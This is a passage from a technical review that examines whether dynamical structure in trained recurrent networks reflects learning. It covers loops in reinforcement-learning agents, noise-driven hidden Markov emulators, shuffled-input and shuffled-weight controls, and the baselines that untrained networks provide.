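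They propose searching only over transformations that correspond to a real relabelling of states. In a test on simple one-dimensional systems, some settling to a fixed point and some chaotic, their method recognised relabelled copies that DSA missed. However, they had given it a family of relabellings that included the right one, and for two recurrent networks nobody would know which family to search.

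A single distance between a trained and an untrained network is therefore weak evidence about learning unless it is compared with a baseline of distances among many untrained networks that receive the same input. Comparisons among trained models alone, such as those in *Pixels over Symbols* (2026), lack this baseline.

Dynamical similarity analysis used to be slow enough to be an obstacle. Ostrow and colleagues needed between 30 seconds and a few minutes for each comparison. At one minute each, a baseline comparing all 4,950 pairs of 100 networks would take about 83 hours. Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues (2025), in *Fast dynamical similarity analysis*, made the method about 15 times faster, with similar accuracy on constructed ring and line attractors. At that speed, the same baseline would take about five and a half hours.

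## Closed loops in the hidden states of reinforcement-learning agents

In most of the tasks so far, the network could not influence its inputs. A reinforcement-learning agent's actions, however, determine what it observes next. Once the agent starts repeating the same sequence of actions, its observations repeat too, and repeating input can drive even an untrained network's hidden state into a loop. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* reports closed loops in the hidden states of many trained agents and attributes them to learning. It supports this with three comparisons against random networks or random states, but none runs an ordinary untrained network on the trained agents' observations.

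### The agents and their loops

The maze agents were GRUs that moved through 10 × 10 grids in which each cell had a 30 per cent chance of being an obstacle. They saw only the 3 × 3 block of cells around them. When an agent reached the goal, it returned to the start of the same maze with its hidden state intact, so it could use what it had found in earlier episodes to shorten its route. Training used evolution strategies, which involve making random changes to the weights and favouring those that score well. The score depended on the length of the last route.

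Other agents played Procgen, a set of arcade-style games with automatically generated levels, and received 64 × 64 colour images as input. In each trial, the agent played two to five episodes on one level, again carrying its memory over from one episode to the next.

Once an agent had found a good route, its hidden state traced the same closed curve in every episode, and the curve closed to within about $10^{-5}$ in the full hidden-state space. After a random push, the state usually returned to the curve. Recovery took much longer in two games, *Bossfight* and *Bigfish*, where enemies or fish move on their own and the observations repeat less exactly.

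The researchers call these curves limit cycles of a joint system, which combines the agent's hidden state with the environment's state. *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025) had already applied this view to GRU agents in a planar navigation task, using repeated stimulation to "detect and induce" limit cycles.

The second claim is that the geometry of the loops corresponds to behaviour. The researchers turned each route into a map whose values fall with distance from the route, and reduced each loop to its average hidden state. In a canonical correlation analysis of 20,000 routes per setting, the first ten correlations all exceeded 0.7. Distances between routes correlated with distances between loops at 0.95 for Mamba agents in mazes, and at 0.85 for Mamba agents and 0.75 for GRU agents in the game *Jumper*.

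### What a repeating input does on its own

As proved in the first section, a contracting network settles into a single loop when its input repeats. For an agent on a fixed route, the input repeats every episode. By the rough calculation in the section on belief states, an untrained GRU with PyTorch's default weights keeps at most about 65 per cent of a small disturbance at each step. A gap of 10 would therefore shrink to $10^{-5}$ in about 32 steps, which is within three episodes on a 12-step route.

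An untrained network guided along the route would thus close its loop as precisely as the trained agents did. It would also recover from a push to its hidden state, as long as its observations stayed the same. In the push experiments as described, the researchers changed only the hidden state and not the observations, so recovery is weak evidence of learning.

A driven network can also reproduce the structure of whatever drives it. Hart, Hook and Dawes (2019), in *Embedding and Approximation Theorems for Echo State Networks*, considered a system whose state $x$ lies on a smooth surface of dimension $m$ and moves by an invertible rule $\phi$. The network receives only one number, $\omega(x)$, at each step. If its recurrent matrix $W$ is small enough, its hidden state comes to depend only on the current $x$, through a smooth map $f$ that satisfies

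$$f(x) = \tanh\bigl(W f(\phi^{-1}(x)) + u\,\omega(x) + b\bigr).$$

The map is an embedding if it sends different $x$ to different hidden states and does not crease or flatten the surface anywhere. The network then contains a complete copy of the driving system, possibly bent and stretched. Hart and his co-authors proved that, for networks with at least $2m+1$ units and typical observation functions, random weights give an embedding with nonzero probability. They conjectured that the probability is one.

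Grigoryeva, Hart and Ortega (2021), in *Learning strange attractors with reservoir systems*, proved the stronger statement for random linear networks. Hart (2025), in *Generic and Isometric Embeddings in Reservoir Computers*, extended it to nonlinear networks in a different sense. Among all smooth update rules that synchronise with their input, if a rule fails to embed its driver, almost any small change to it gives a rule that succeeds. Tanh networks of a fixed size are only a small subset of these rules, so this result does not by itself settle the conjecture for them.

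Hart and colleagues point out that, if the conjecture holds, a randomly wired nervous system with a single light sensor would acquire a copy of its surroundings' dynamics without learning or natural selection. Similarly, a loop in an agent's routine should reappear as a loop in the hidden states of almost any network that follows the routine. Three units are enough because a loop is one-dimensional.

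The theorems do not rule out a role for learning. First, they assume that the network does not affect the system driving it, which is true when observations are replayed but not when an agent acts. Second, an embedding keeps a loop from tearing or overlapping itself, but it need not preserve distances. Hart proves that some reservoirs preserve them, but only by constructing a special update rule. The theorems therefore do not predict a correlation of 0.95 between distances for a random network. However, the researchers report no corresponding figure for untrained networks, and these might also show a high correlation because similar routes tend to produce similar observations.

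### Diverging copies of random agents

The first comparison measures whether two nearly identical runs converge or separate. The researchers perturbed an agent slightly, tracked the distance $\delta$ between the original and perturbed runs for $K = 1{,}000$ steps, and computed

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\ln\frac{\delta_{k+1}}{\delta_k} = \frac{1}{K-1}\ln\frac{\delta_K}{\delta_0}.$$

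The sum telescopes, so only the first and last distances matter. If the distance grows from $10^{-6}$ to 1, the exponent is 0.014 whether the growth took 20 steps or 900. Its sign shows only whether the runs ended further apart than they began.

In all three settings (GRUs in mazes, GRUs in *Jumper* and Mamba in *Jumper*), the exponents were mostly negative for trained agents and positive for random ones. The researchers interpret the positive exponents as chaos, but they do not say how they initialised the random networks, and at least three things could make the exponents positive.

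One is the scale of the weights. By the same rough calculation as before, a GRU without input becomes unstable at a gain of about 2, which is about 3.5 times the gain from PyTorch's default initialization. The paper's networks had 256 to 512 units, so standard normal weights without rescaling would give them a gain of at least 16.

Scale cannot explain the Mamba result. Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon (2024), in *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners*, proved that the Lyapunov exponent of Mamba's recurrent state is never positive, whatever its parameters. Mamba multiplies every component of its state at each step by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the input but not on the state, so two copies that receive the same inputs cannot separate exponentially. If the copies of the random Mamba agents did diverge, they must have acted differently and therefore received different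 inputs.

That points to the loop through the environment. Ger and Barak (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*, show how such a loop can be unstable even when the network is not. They trained networks of 100 tanh units to bring a moving mass to rest at a target, with only its position as input. The starting gain was 0.1, so the networks forgot their inputs almost at once. Early in training, they learned to push the mass back in proportion to its distance from the target. For position $p$, velocity $v$ and a push of strength $c$, this gives

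$$p_{t+1} = p_t + v_t, \qquad v_{t+1} = v_t - c\,p_t,$$

a system with eigenvalues $1 \pm i\sqrt{c}$. Their absolute value is $\sqrt{1+c}$, which is always above 1. With $c = 0.04$, the swings grow by 2 per cent a step, or 2.7-fold over a 50-step episode. Stability came later in training, when the networks began to estimate the velocity. A change from a positive to a negative exponent can thus be a real effect of learning, but it may reflect better control of the environment and not a change in how the hidden state responds to a given input.

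A third possibility is that the exponents differ in sign because the trained agent chooses its actions less randomly. Suppose the two copies of each agent draw their actions independently. An untrained maze agent that gives all four moves about the same probability will choose differently from its copy about three times in four, so the two will soon be in different places. A trained agent that nearly always favors one move strongly will usually stay with its copy, and if they do separate, each return to the start brings them back together.

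The researchers also tested contraction more directly by linearising the dynamics of a trained GRU agent at 50 points on its loop. All the eigenvalues had negative real parts, which in their continuous-time approximation means that small displacements shrink. They did not run this test on a random network. They describe the test using the formula for a plain network without input, $\tanh(Wh+b)-h$. An untrained plain network with PyTorch's default weights would pass, because its eigenvalues would all have real parts below about −0.42.

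Stability at each separate point does not guarantee stability along the path either. A discrete example shows why. The matrices

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix}0&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}$$

have no eigenvalue other than zero, yet applying $A_1$ and then $A_2$ multiplies the second coordinate by 4.

Replaying one recorded sequence of observations to both copies would distinguish between these explanations. If a random GRU still diverged, its weights would be too large for contraction. If it converged, the original sign would have come from its actions and their effect on the environment.

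### 100,000 starting states and one recorded route

For the second comparison, the researchers recorded a trained agent's observations and actions on one pass of its settled route. They then started the same network from 100,000 random hidden states, fed each copy the recorded observations repeatedly for 1,000 steps, and discarded any copy whose state had not settled into a loop. For the rest, they checked whether the readout would choose the recorded action at every step of the loop.

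Many different loops survived the first filter, but only a few tight clusters of them produced the right actions. The researchers call the rest "ghost orbits", because an agent following one would leave the route and stop receiving the observations that sustain the loop. They report that only trained networks have loops that pass both filters, and conclude that these loops are not a by-product of resetting the environment.

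An untrained network fails the second filter by construction, because its readout was never fitted to the task. If its actions were independent guesses among four moves, it would match a 12-step route about once in 17 million tries. A contracting network would get fewer than 100,000 tries, since all its starting states end up in the same loop. The failure therefore reflects the untrained readout, regardless of what the hidden states contain.

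Self-sustaining loops are also easy to find in untrained agents. Suppose an agent always takes its highest-scoring move and its memory is so short that only its last $m$ observations affect the choice. In a fixed maze, its last $m$ positions then determine the next one. There are finitely many sequences of $m$ positions, so one must eventually recur, and from then on the agent repeats itself forever, perhaps by walking into the same wall. Its hidden state settles, its actions keep producing the same sequence of observations, and it would pass the filter if the researchers compared it with its own recorded actions. The trained agents' loops also pass through the goal.

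The number of loops is more interesting than the action check. A network that contracts everywhere has exactly one loop for a given input, so the trained GRU, which has more than one, cannot be contracting everywhere. *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks* (2020) calls the number of stable responses to one input sequence the network's "echo index". An index above 1 means the network lacks the echo state property, and can indicate either a useful memory of context or faulty training. Here it may well be useful, because the same 3 × 3 view appears in many mazes but requires different moves, so the agent needs some record of which maze it is in. Some of the ghost orbits could be memories of other mazes, which give the wrong actions only because the observations come from this one.

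An untrained GRU with default weights should have an index of 1, so counting its loops would probably distinguish it clearly from the trained network. Random networks with much larger weights can also have several stable responses, so the count would have to include those networks too. The study does not report how many loops its random networks had.

### Why the correlation baseline stops at three dimensions

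The third comparison, between loops and routes, used the artificial random states described in the first section. These states produce the recorded action at every step but match behaviour along only about three dimensions.

The method itself predicts a limit of three. The analysis reduces each loop to its average state. Because the random vectors are independent from step to step, most of the randomness cancels in the average. What remains is roughly

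$$\bar h \approx \sum_{a=1}^{4} f_a\,\mu_a,$$

where $f_a$ is the share of steps on which the agent makes move $a$, and $\mu_a$ is the average artificial state for that move. The four shares add up to 1, so they provide only three free numbers. The baseline therefore contains little more than how often the agent went up, down, left and right, which says something about where a route leads but nothing about the order of the moves.

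This rules out one trivial explanation of the trained agents' result. Chance is also an implausible explanation, because with 512 units, a route map of 441 cells and 10,000 unrelated samples, the largest expected correlation would be about 0.4.

An untrained network that received the agents' observations would have more information. The average state of a nearly linear network is approximately a fixed linear transformation of its average input, as described in the section on speech. In the mazes, the input covers nine cells and the agent always occupies the middle one, so the average contains up to eight numbers about the walls along the route, which is already more than three. Any nonlinearity could add information about which views occurred together or in what order.

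It is hard to predict whether these extra dimensions would correlate strongly with the shape of the route. The walls next to a path constrain its shape only loosely. On the first three dimensions, an untrained network could even do worse than the artificial states, since those states encode the moves directly. In the Procgen games, an untrained network could come closer to the trained one, because the average image of a level may reveal much of its layout.

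### Replacing the agent's memory

The study's best evidence concerns whether the agent uses its hidden state. As the first section reported, giving a maze agent a hidden state from a finished run cut the time it needed to settle on a good route from about 250 steps to 50. This advantage depended on the directions in the state that correlated best with behaviour. To isolate those directions, the researchers converted the state to the coordinates of the canonical correlation analysis, replaced some of them with noise and converted the state back.

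Noise in the other directions did little harm, as expected, because noise in a strongly contracting direction fades within a few steps in any network. Noise in the aligned directions removed the whole advantage, so those directions carry something the agent needs, which correlation alone could not establish. Starting an agent with the final state from a different maze would show whether it needs information about the particular maze or just a hidden state that is already in its normal working range.

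The researchers ran this test only on GRU agents in mazes, and it does not show where the useful structure came from. An agent can learn to use random recurrent dynamics, as Wang, He and Jin showed with frozen GRUs. Repeating the injection test on an agent with frozen random recurrent weights would show whether that agent can also store a route and resume it.

### The missing control

Another study, *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023), has already moved an untrained network along a trained agent's path. The researchers trained LSTM agents that sensed only their own motion to reach a given point in simulated houses. The agents succeeded 95 per cent of the time in houses they had never encountered. To find out what their memories contained, the researchers gave an agent's final hidden state to a second agent, the "probe", which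 they trained to make the same journey.

Each journey's score reflected success and how close the path was to the shortest one. The first agents scored 62.9 and the probes 85.0, a difference of 22 points. One control group of probes received an empty memory, and the other received the memory of an untrained LSTM that had followed the trained agent's path. The untrained memory was no better than the empty one, and probes with trained memories beat both controls by 13 points. The controls thus reduced the apparent benefit of the memory from 22 points to 13, but gave good evidence that the remaining benefit came from training.

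Wijmans and colleagues also trained networks to draw a floor plan from an agent's final hidden state. The overlap with the true plan averaged 32.5 per cent for trained agents and 12.5 per cent for untrained ones.

This control is much closer to what the loop study needs, because the untrained network receives the same history and a new network learns to read its memory. But the untrained network again has a short memory. At the rate calculated in the section on sentiment classifiers, a random LSTM with no forget bias keeps less than a millionth of a trace after 50 steps, while the trained agents used up to 1,000 steps of history. A reservoir with a longer memory might have done better.

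For the loops, a stronger version would go as follows:

1. Record everything that trained agents observe in several thousand mazes, from the first exploratory step to the settled route.
2. Feed these recordings to untrained networks of the same type and size, with at least 20 random draws at each of several gains.
3. Average each network's states over the final loop, fit the canonical correlations on some mazes and score them on others. Do the same for the average observation, without any network.
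4. Fit one readout to the recorded actions across many mazes, and count how often it reproduces a whole route in a new maze.

The recordings need to include the exploration because a trained agent's hidden state may still hold information from it when the agent reaches its settled route. Using a single readout for all mazes also matters, because a readout fitted to one short route could match almost any sequence of actions, as in the odour tasks. The most informative test would compare pairs of mazes in which the last few views are identical but the correct moves differ. An untrained network with a short memory has to produce nearly the same output in both, while a trained agent that retains information from its exploration can distinguish them.

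## Networks driven by noise, and what shuffling or removing the input shows

An agent on a fixed route receives the same observations repeatedly, which alone can produce a loop in its hidden states. Independent random noise has no such pattern, so if a network that receives only noise follows an orderly path, the order must come from its weights. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained networks with only noise as input.

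Their networks had to imitate hidden Markov models, which switch at random among a few hidden states and emit symbols with probabilities that depend on the current state. The simplest model had two states and switched with probability 0.05 at each step, so a state lasted 20 steps on average. One state emitted symbol 1 on 99 per cent of its steps, the other emitted symbol 3 at the same rate, and both otherwise emitted symbol 2. Other models had three to five states in a chain, three fully connected states, or four states in a ring.

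The networks were plain recurrent networks with ReLU units. In the main analyses, each had 150 units and received 100 independent Gaussian numbers at every step. A linear readout scored each symbol, and a random draw based on the scores chose the output. The draw did not feed back into the network, so a long run of one symbol had to come from the hidden state.

Training used the Sinkhorn divergence, which softly pairs a batch of generated sequences with a batch of target sequences and measures how far apart the pairs are. This was necessary because the network and its target are both random, so their outputs could not be compared symbol by symbol. After training, the networks closely reproduced the statistics of their targets.

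### An orbit sustained by noise

The trained networks had only one fixed point, although the model they imitated had two states. Without noise, the hidden state settled at this point from every random starting point tested. With noise, it moved in one direction around a closed orbit, because the noise kept pushing it outwards while the recurrent weights pulled it back.

The orbit had slow stretches, where one symbol was much more likely than the others, and fast stretches between them. Torre and colleagues mapped these by measuring the "residency time", the average number of steps before the most likely symbol changed. They divided the states into three zones:

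| Zone | Residency time | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster | more than 8 steps | small displacements shrink; different noise leads to different paths |
| Kick-zone | 2 to 8 steps | displacements grow in a few directions |
| Transition | less than 2 steps | the state moves to the next cluster almost regardless of the noise |

Any network whose most likely symbol changes has states with short and long residency times, so finding both kinds is not evidence of learning. The growth of displacements in the kick-zones is more informative because it shows where a little noise can trigger a switch.

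In the network trained on the two-state model, two groups of three units triggered the switches. These "kick neurons" were silent in one cluster, close to their activation threshold in the kick-zone, and active during the transition. The units in each group excited one another and inhibited the other group. Two larger populations, with about 70 units, accumulated the noise and drove the kick neurons.

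To test this circuit, the researchers silenced the kick neurons or removed the noise input to the population that drove them. Either intervention kept the state in its cluster for the 60 steps of the test. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the two-state model goes 60 steps without switching only about 5 per cent of the time, and the altered and unaltered runs received identical noise. Doubling the kick neurons' activity made the state overshoot the next cluster. Similar interventions on units outside the noise-accumulating populations did not stop the switching.

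The number of slow regions did not always match the number of hidden states. Networks trained on longer chains kept a single orbit with no extra slow regions, and represented the intermediate states by changing the angle between the readout and the orbit. Counting clusters would therefore have given the wrong number of states for these networks. Networks trained on the fully connected and ring models formed several orbits, each linking a pair of slow regions.

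### From one fixed point to an orbit

The study tracked the dynamics throughout training, which serves much the same purpose as the separate group of untrained networks it lacks. The activity first stayed around a single fixed point, then went through a brief unstable phase before forming a stable orbit. During the unstable phase, the loss fell for a second time and the rate of switching between clusters moved to the target rate. This sequence occurred with all six types of target. The architecture and the noise distribution stayed the same, so the change in the weights must have produced the orbit.

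The starting network has a short memory, which is a common weakness of untrained controls. Its weights were drawn from the same range as PyTorch's defaults, which gives a spectral radius of about 0.58. About half the ReLU units are inactive at any moment, which lowers the effective radius to about 0.41. A pulse of noise therefore fades to about 1 per cent of its initial size in five steps, whereas the target's states last 20 steps on average.

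A reservoir with a higher gain could do better. Suppose one component of its activity keeps a fraction $\rho$ of its value at each step and adds fresh Gaussian noise, and a readout chooses symbol 1 or 3 according to the component's sign. The probability that the sign changes in one step is

$$\frac{\arccos \rho}{\pi},$$

which is 0.05 when $\rho$ is about 0.988. This reservoir would switch as often as the two-state model without any learned recurrent weights.

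The reservoir would also score well on three of the study's four measures: the frequency of each symbol, how often the symbol changes, and the probabilities of moving from one symbol to the next. These measures depend on at most two successive symbols, but the reservoir would differ from its target over longer spans. Excluding the rare symbol 2, the correlation between outputs ten steps apart would be 0.69, compared with 0.35 for the hidden Markov model. The fourth measure compares whole sequences and might detect this difference.

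The distribution of times between switches would be a more direct test for both networks. In the two-state model, these times have a mean of 20 steps and a standard deviation of 19.5, so switching is very irregular. Torre and colleagues describe the trained network's switching as "quasi-periodic". If its intervals are nearly regular, the two-state model would be a poor match.

### Removing the noise or changing its strength

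Without noise, the trained network settled to a single fixed point, which showed that it did not generate its own rhythm or have a separate stable state for each symbol. The network before training also settles to a single fixed point, so only the runs with noise revealed the difference between the two.

The researchers also varied the variance of the noise from 0.1 to 4 and report that the orbit's radius grew in proportion. But the update rule in the paper implies a different relationship, for any weights. The rule is

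$$h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(W h_{t-1} + U x_t),$$

with no constant offset. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for any positive $c$, doubling every noise value doubles every hidden state, provided the network starts at zero. The radius should therefore grow with the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. A 40-fold increase in variance would enlarge the orbit only 6.3-fold.

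This scaling would also hold before training, so an orbit that grows with the noise is not evidence of a learned mechanism. Stronger noise would not change when the network switches either, because doubling all three scores leaves the same symbol with the highest score. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's explanation, self-induced stochastic resonance, in which noise slowly pushes a system to a threshold and the strength of the noise helps set the timing. The explanation could still hold if the networks had constant offsets that the equation leaves out, because these would give the threshold a fixed height.

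### Input can suppress chaos

In the hidden Markov networks, the input drove the movement, which stopped when the input was removed. In a random network with a high gain, input can instead make disorderly activity regular.

Rajan, Abbott and Sompolinsky (2009), in *Stimulus-Dependent Suppression of Chaos in Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied a random network of 1,000 units with a gain of 1.5. The units received sine waves of the same frequency and amplitude, each with its own random phase.

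| Input at 4 Hz | Activity of the same random network |
|---|---|
| none | chaotic |
| amplitude 0.04 | a rhythm at the input's frequency on top of chaotic fluctuations |
| amplitude 0.2 | perfectly periodic |

This is partly because the input moves the units away from the steepest part of their response curve, so the network amplifies small differences less. The input doesn't have to push the units into the flat parts of the curve. Near the onset of chaos, an input weaker than the network's internal feedback can be enough.

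The input amplitude needed to suppress the chaos depends on the input's frequency. At 20 Hz the chaos disappeared at an amplitude of 0.44, but between 3 and 7 Hz, 0.2 was enough. A higher gain required stronger input. The part of the response that followed the input grew steadily with amplitude, with no visible change where the chaos ended. Averaging over many trials could therefore hide the transition, because it removes the chaotic fluctuations.

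Whether input suppresses chaos also depends on the fraction of units that receive it. Takasu and Aoyagi (2023), in *Suppression of chaos in a partially driven recurrent neural network*, found that even very strong input cannot stop the chaos when this fraction is below a critical value, which depends only on how chaotic the network is without input.

A comparison between trained and random networks can therefore have different results with and without input. Suppose a network has learned to produce a rhythm on its own. Without input, it differs clearly from a chaotic random network, but under a strong periodic input both are periodic. Goudar and Buonomano's handwriting networks had to write without input, the condition in which their chaotic reservoir did worst.

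### Why shuffled input alone cannot establish learning

As the first section showed, shuffling the input can destroy an orderly trajectory in an untrained network too, and the effect can be larger than in a trained one.

The linear unit from the discussion of dynamical similarity analysis, which keeps a fraction $a$ of its activity while its input keeps a fraction $\phi$ of its own, shows how. The correlation between the unit's successive states is

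$$r = \frac{a + \phi}{1 + a\phi}.$$

Thorough shuffling removes the input's correlation over time, so $\phi$ becomes 0 and $r$ becomes $a$. Suppose that training raises $a$ from 0.5 to 0.9, and that $\phi$ is 0.9:

| Unit | Intact input | Shuffled input | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, $a = 0.5$ | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Trained, $a = 0.9$ | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

With the intact input, the trained and untrained units both change smoothly and look almost the same. Shuffling the input reduces the untrained unit's smoothness more, because most of that smoothness came from the input. A large effect of shuffling can therefore indicate a short memory rather than learning. The smoothness that remains after shuffling is more useful here because it depends only on the unit's own memory.

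### The two-by-two design

To separate learning from the order of the input, an experimenter needs trained and untrained networks, each with intact and shuffled input. Suppose the input is a repeating phrase, and the experimenter measures how much of the variance in the position within the phrase a linear readout can explain. Each of the four conditions gets its own refitted readout. The numbers below are invented:

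| Invented case | Trained, intact | Trained, shuffled | Untrained, intact | Untrained, shuffled | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

The interaction is the effect of shuffling on the trained network minus its effect on the untrained one. In case A it is

$$(0.90 - 0.30) - (0.70 - 0.25) = 0.15.$$

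The trained network has the same scores in cases A and B, so an experimenter who tested only trained networks could not tell the cases apart. In case A, shuffling lowers the untrained network's score by 0.45, three quarters of the drop in the trained network's score, so most of the sensitivity to order was there before training. In case B, training created most of it.

Case C has no interaction, but training still raised the score by 0.60 with either kind of input. The network learned something that hardly depends on the order of the input, such as generating its own rhythm that matches the timing of the phrase. The experimenter therefore also has to compare the trained and untrained scores directly, because a network can learn something even when the interaction is zero.

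The size of the interaction depends on the scale of the measure. In case A, shuffling multiplies the unexplained variance by 7 in the trained network and by 2.5 in the untrained one, which looks like a much bigger contrast than an interaction of 0.15. The experimenter should choose the scale in advance. The experimenter can also pair each trained network with its own starting weights and calculate an interaction for every pair, which helps. If ten pairs gave an average of 0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.10 (also invented), the average would be nearly five standard errors from zero.

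Shuffled sequences are also unfamiliar to the trained network, and this alone could lower its score. Testing the network on an intact but unfamiliar phrase would help separate the effect of unfamiliarity from the effect of order. The untrained networks also need to be tested at several gains, because a network with chaotic activity would respond differently to the same shuffling than one whose activity fades quickly.

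### A published two-by-two

Laje and Buonomano (2012), in *Complexity without chaos*, made the same kind of comparison, using a second input pulse instead of a shuffled input. They built ten random networks of 800 units with a gain of 1.8, well inside the chaotic range. A 50-millisecond pulse started each trial, and the network then ran without further input. They trained the recurrent weights so that one pulse would reliably produce the same two-second trajectory it had produced before training, and they gave the other pulse no training target.

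They measured how quickly nearby trajectories separated, using the largest Lyapunov exponent. A positive value means exponential separation.

| Pulse | Exponent before training (per second) | After training | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 7.12 | 0.05 | 7.07 |
| Control | 7.29 | 3.05 | 4.24 |

An exponent of 7.12 would enlarge a very small difference about 1.5 million times in two seconds. After training, the same difference would grow by a factor of about 1.1 with the trained pulse and 450 with the control pulse. With the trained pulse, the networks reproduced their target trajectories with an average correlation of 0.96, despite random starting states.

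The interaction between pulse and training was 2.83 per second. An analysis that also covered the period after the two-second window found a significant interaction ($p = 2 \times 10^{-5}$). But the fall with the control pulse was 60 per cent as large as the fall with the trained pulse, so comparing only the trained pulse before and after training would have overstated how specific the learning was. A lower gain would calm the activity after both pulses about equally, so it could explain the shared part of the fall but not the difference.

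Several seconds after the trained window ended, eight of the ten trained networks were chaotic and the other two had settled into limit cycles. An experimenter who looked only at this later activity would have missed the stable trajectories that training created.

### Silenced and replaced inputs in other studies

Removing the input is a stronger test when the trained network should stay active without it. In *Sufficient conditions for offline reactivation in recurrent neural networks*, Krishna, Bredenberg and colleagues (2025) trained noisy networks to track an animal's position from its velocity, or its head direction from its turning speed. They then set the input to zero, leaving only internal noise. The networks kept moving through states they had visited during the task.

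Krishna and colleagues derived this behaviour from the need to correct noise. If $p(r)$ is the probability of the network state $r$ during the task, the best correction pushes the state towards more probable states. With no input, the activity follows

$$dr = \sigma^2 \nabla \log p(r)\,dt + \sqrt{2}\,\sigma\,d\eta,$$

where $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise during the task and $d\eta$ is a random increment. The noise has twice its earlier variance, which makes this a standard method for sampling from $p(r)$. In the long run, the silent network should visit each state as often as it did during the task. The simulations also worked without the extra noise.

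The positions decoded from random networks had a different distribution, but an untrained readout could produce that difference on its own. Comparing networks trained on different paths gives better evidence. When the simulated animal spent its training time mostly in a ring around the centre of the space, the positions decoded from the silent network also formed a ring, whereas those from networks trained on evenly spread paths covered the space more evenly. Both groups of networks received the same kind of noise during the silent test, so the difference must have come from what they had learned.

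Replacing a patterned input with a constant one tests whether the network can produce the pattern itself. In *Learning multiple variable-speed sequences in striatum via cortical tutoring*, a network learned to activate its units in sequence while receiving a time-varying input, and it continued to produce the sequence when every unit received the same constant input. A constant input has no order in time, so the order of the sequence must have come from the weights. Changing the level of the constant input could change the speed of the sequence more than tenfold.

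For language models, experimenters can replace the words that come before a passage. In *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020) gave a trained LSTM the second part of 77 long sentences from *Anna Karenina*, preceded either by the original first part or by one of 30 unrelated passages. They measured how many words it took for the difference in each unit's activity between the two contexts to halve. It took fewer than three words for about 70 per cent of the 635 units analysed, and more than seven for about 13 per cent.

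When Chien and colleagues shuffled the earlier words instead of replacing them, most units had similar timescales in both cases. They concluded that these units respond mainly to which words are present, not to their order. In a small group, mostly units with long timescales, the effect of replacement lasted longer than the effect of shuffling.

The study did not compare these timescales with those of an untrained LSTM. The slowest mode of a random LSTM halves in about 2.4 words with a forget bias of 0 and in about 36 words with a bias of 1, as calculated in the section on sentiment classifiers. Long timescales alone could therefore come from the initialisation. The effect of punctuation is better evidence of learning. When a full stop separated the two parts, most units lost the earlier context almost at once. A full stop has no special status in an untrained network with random word vectors,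 so it should not clear the memory more than any other word.

Shuffling the input in blocks can measure how much context a network uses. Sarkar and Howard (2026), in *Hierarchical temporal receptive windows and zero-shot timescale generalization*, trained a four-layer feedforward network with a built-in memory on sequences of 81 symbols. They shuffled blocks of different lengths, put each layer's responses back in the original order, and compared them with the responses to the intact sequence. The block length at which the match fell to half its maximum rose from about 1 symbol in the first layer to about 110 in the fourth.

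Reordering the responses is necessary because without it, even a layer with no memory would seem to depend on context. Sarkar and Howard attribute the increase across layers to training. However, stacking layers with memory adds context even when their weights are random, as in the untrained speech networks. Showing how much of the increase was learned would require running the same test on the network before training.

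## Shuffled weights: separating what was learned from the random start

An experimenter can also leave the input alone and shuffle the network's weights. To interpret the result, it helps to write the trained recurrent matrix as a sum,

$$W = W_0 + \Delta W,$$

where $W_0$ is the random matrix that training started from and $\Delta W$ is everything that training added. Anyone who saved the starting weights can find $\Delta W$ by subtraction. An untrained network contains only $W_0$, and a full shuffle scrambles both parts together, so neither control tests the learned change separately.

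### The learned change is close to low rank

Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2020), in *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs*, examined the random initial weights and the learned changes in networks of 256 tanh units. They trained the networks on three tasks: remembering the sign of the latest pulse on each of two channels, making a context-dependent decision, and comparing two pulses separated by a delay. Training could change every recurrent weight.

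The changes nevertheless had a simple form. A rank-one matrix responds to only one pattern of activity and produces only one output pattern, and a matrix of rank $R$ combines $R$ such pairs. Schuessler and colleagues replaced $\Delta W$ with its closest approximation of rank $R$ and left $W_0$ intact. When training started from zero recurrent weights, the error vanished at rank 2 for the memory task, 4 for the decision and 6 for the comparison. With random starting weights, a rank between 2 and 10 was enough to bring the error below 5 per cent of its initial value. A rank-10 matrix of this size has 5,020 free numbers, compared with 65,536 for an unrestricted one.

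Some training methods, such as the one in *Supervised learning in spiking neural networks with FORCE training*, constrain the weights to be the sum of a fixed random matrix and a learned low-rank one. Schuessler and colleagues found that ordinary gradient descent produces a similar structure without this constraint, including in a two-layer LSTM that classified film reviews. In that network, a rank-10 approximation of the weight changes preserved the final accuracy, whereas approximating the whole trained matrices took more than half of the 256 available ranks.

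The LSTM therefore still needed its random part. In the three smaller tasks, stronger random weights made $\Delta W$ smaller and, up to the onset of chaos, made learning faster. To test whether $\Delta W$ depended on the particular $W_0$ that training started from, the researchers shuffled the entries of $W_0$ and added the original $\Delta W$. Performance fell sharply in all three tasks, except when the random weights were very weak.

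They explained this with a linear network that learns to turn a constant input into a fixed output. The input reverberates through the random weights, which multiplies it by $B = (I - W_0)^{-1}$. With input vector $m$ and readout vector $w$, gradient descent initially builds

$$\Delta W \propto B^\top w\, m^\top B^\top,$$

so the learned change fits the reverberations of this particular $W_0$. After a shuffle it no longer fits them. To a first approximation, the output then falls to $(1-g^2)^2$ of its target, where $g$ is the gain of $W_0$. That is 41 per cent at a gain of 0.6 and 4 per cent at 0.9.

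### A memory that shuffling removes

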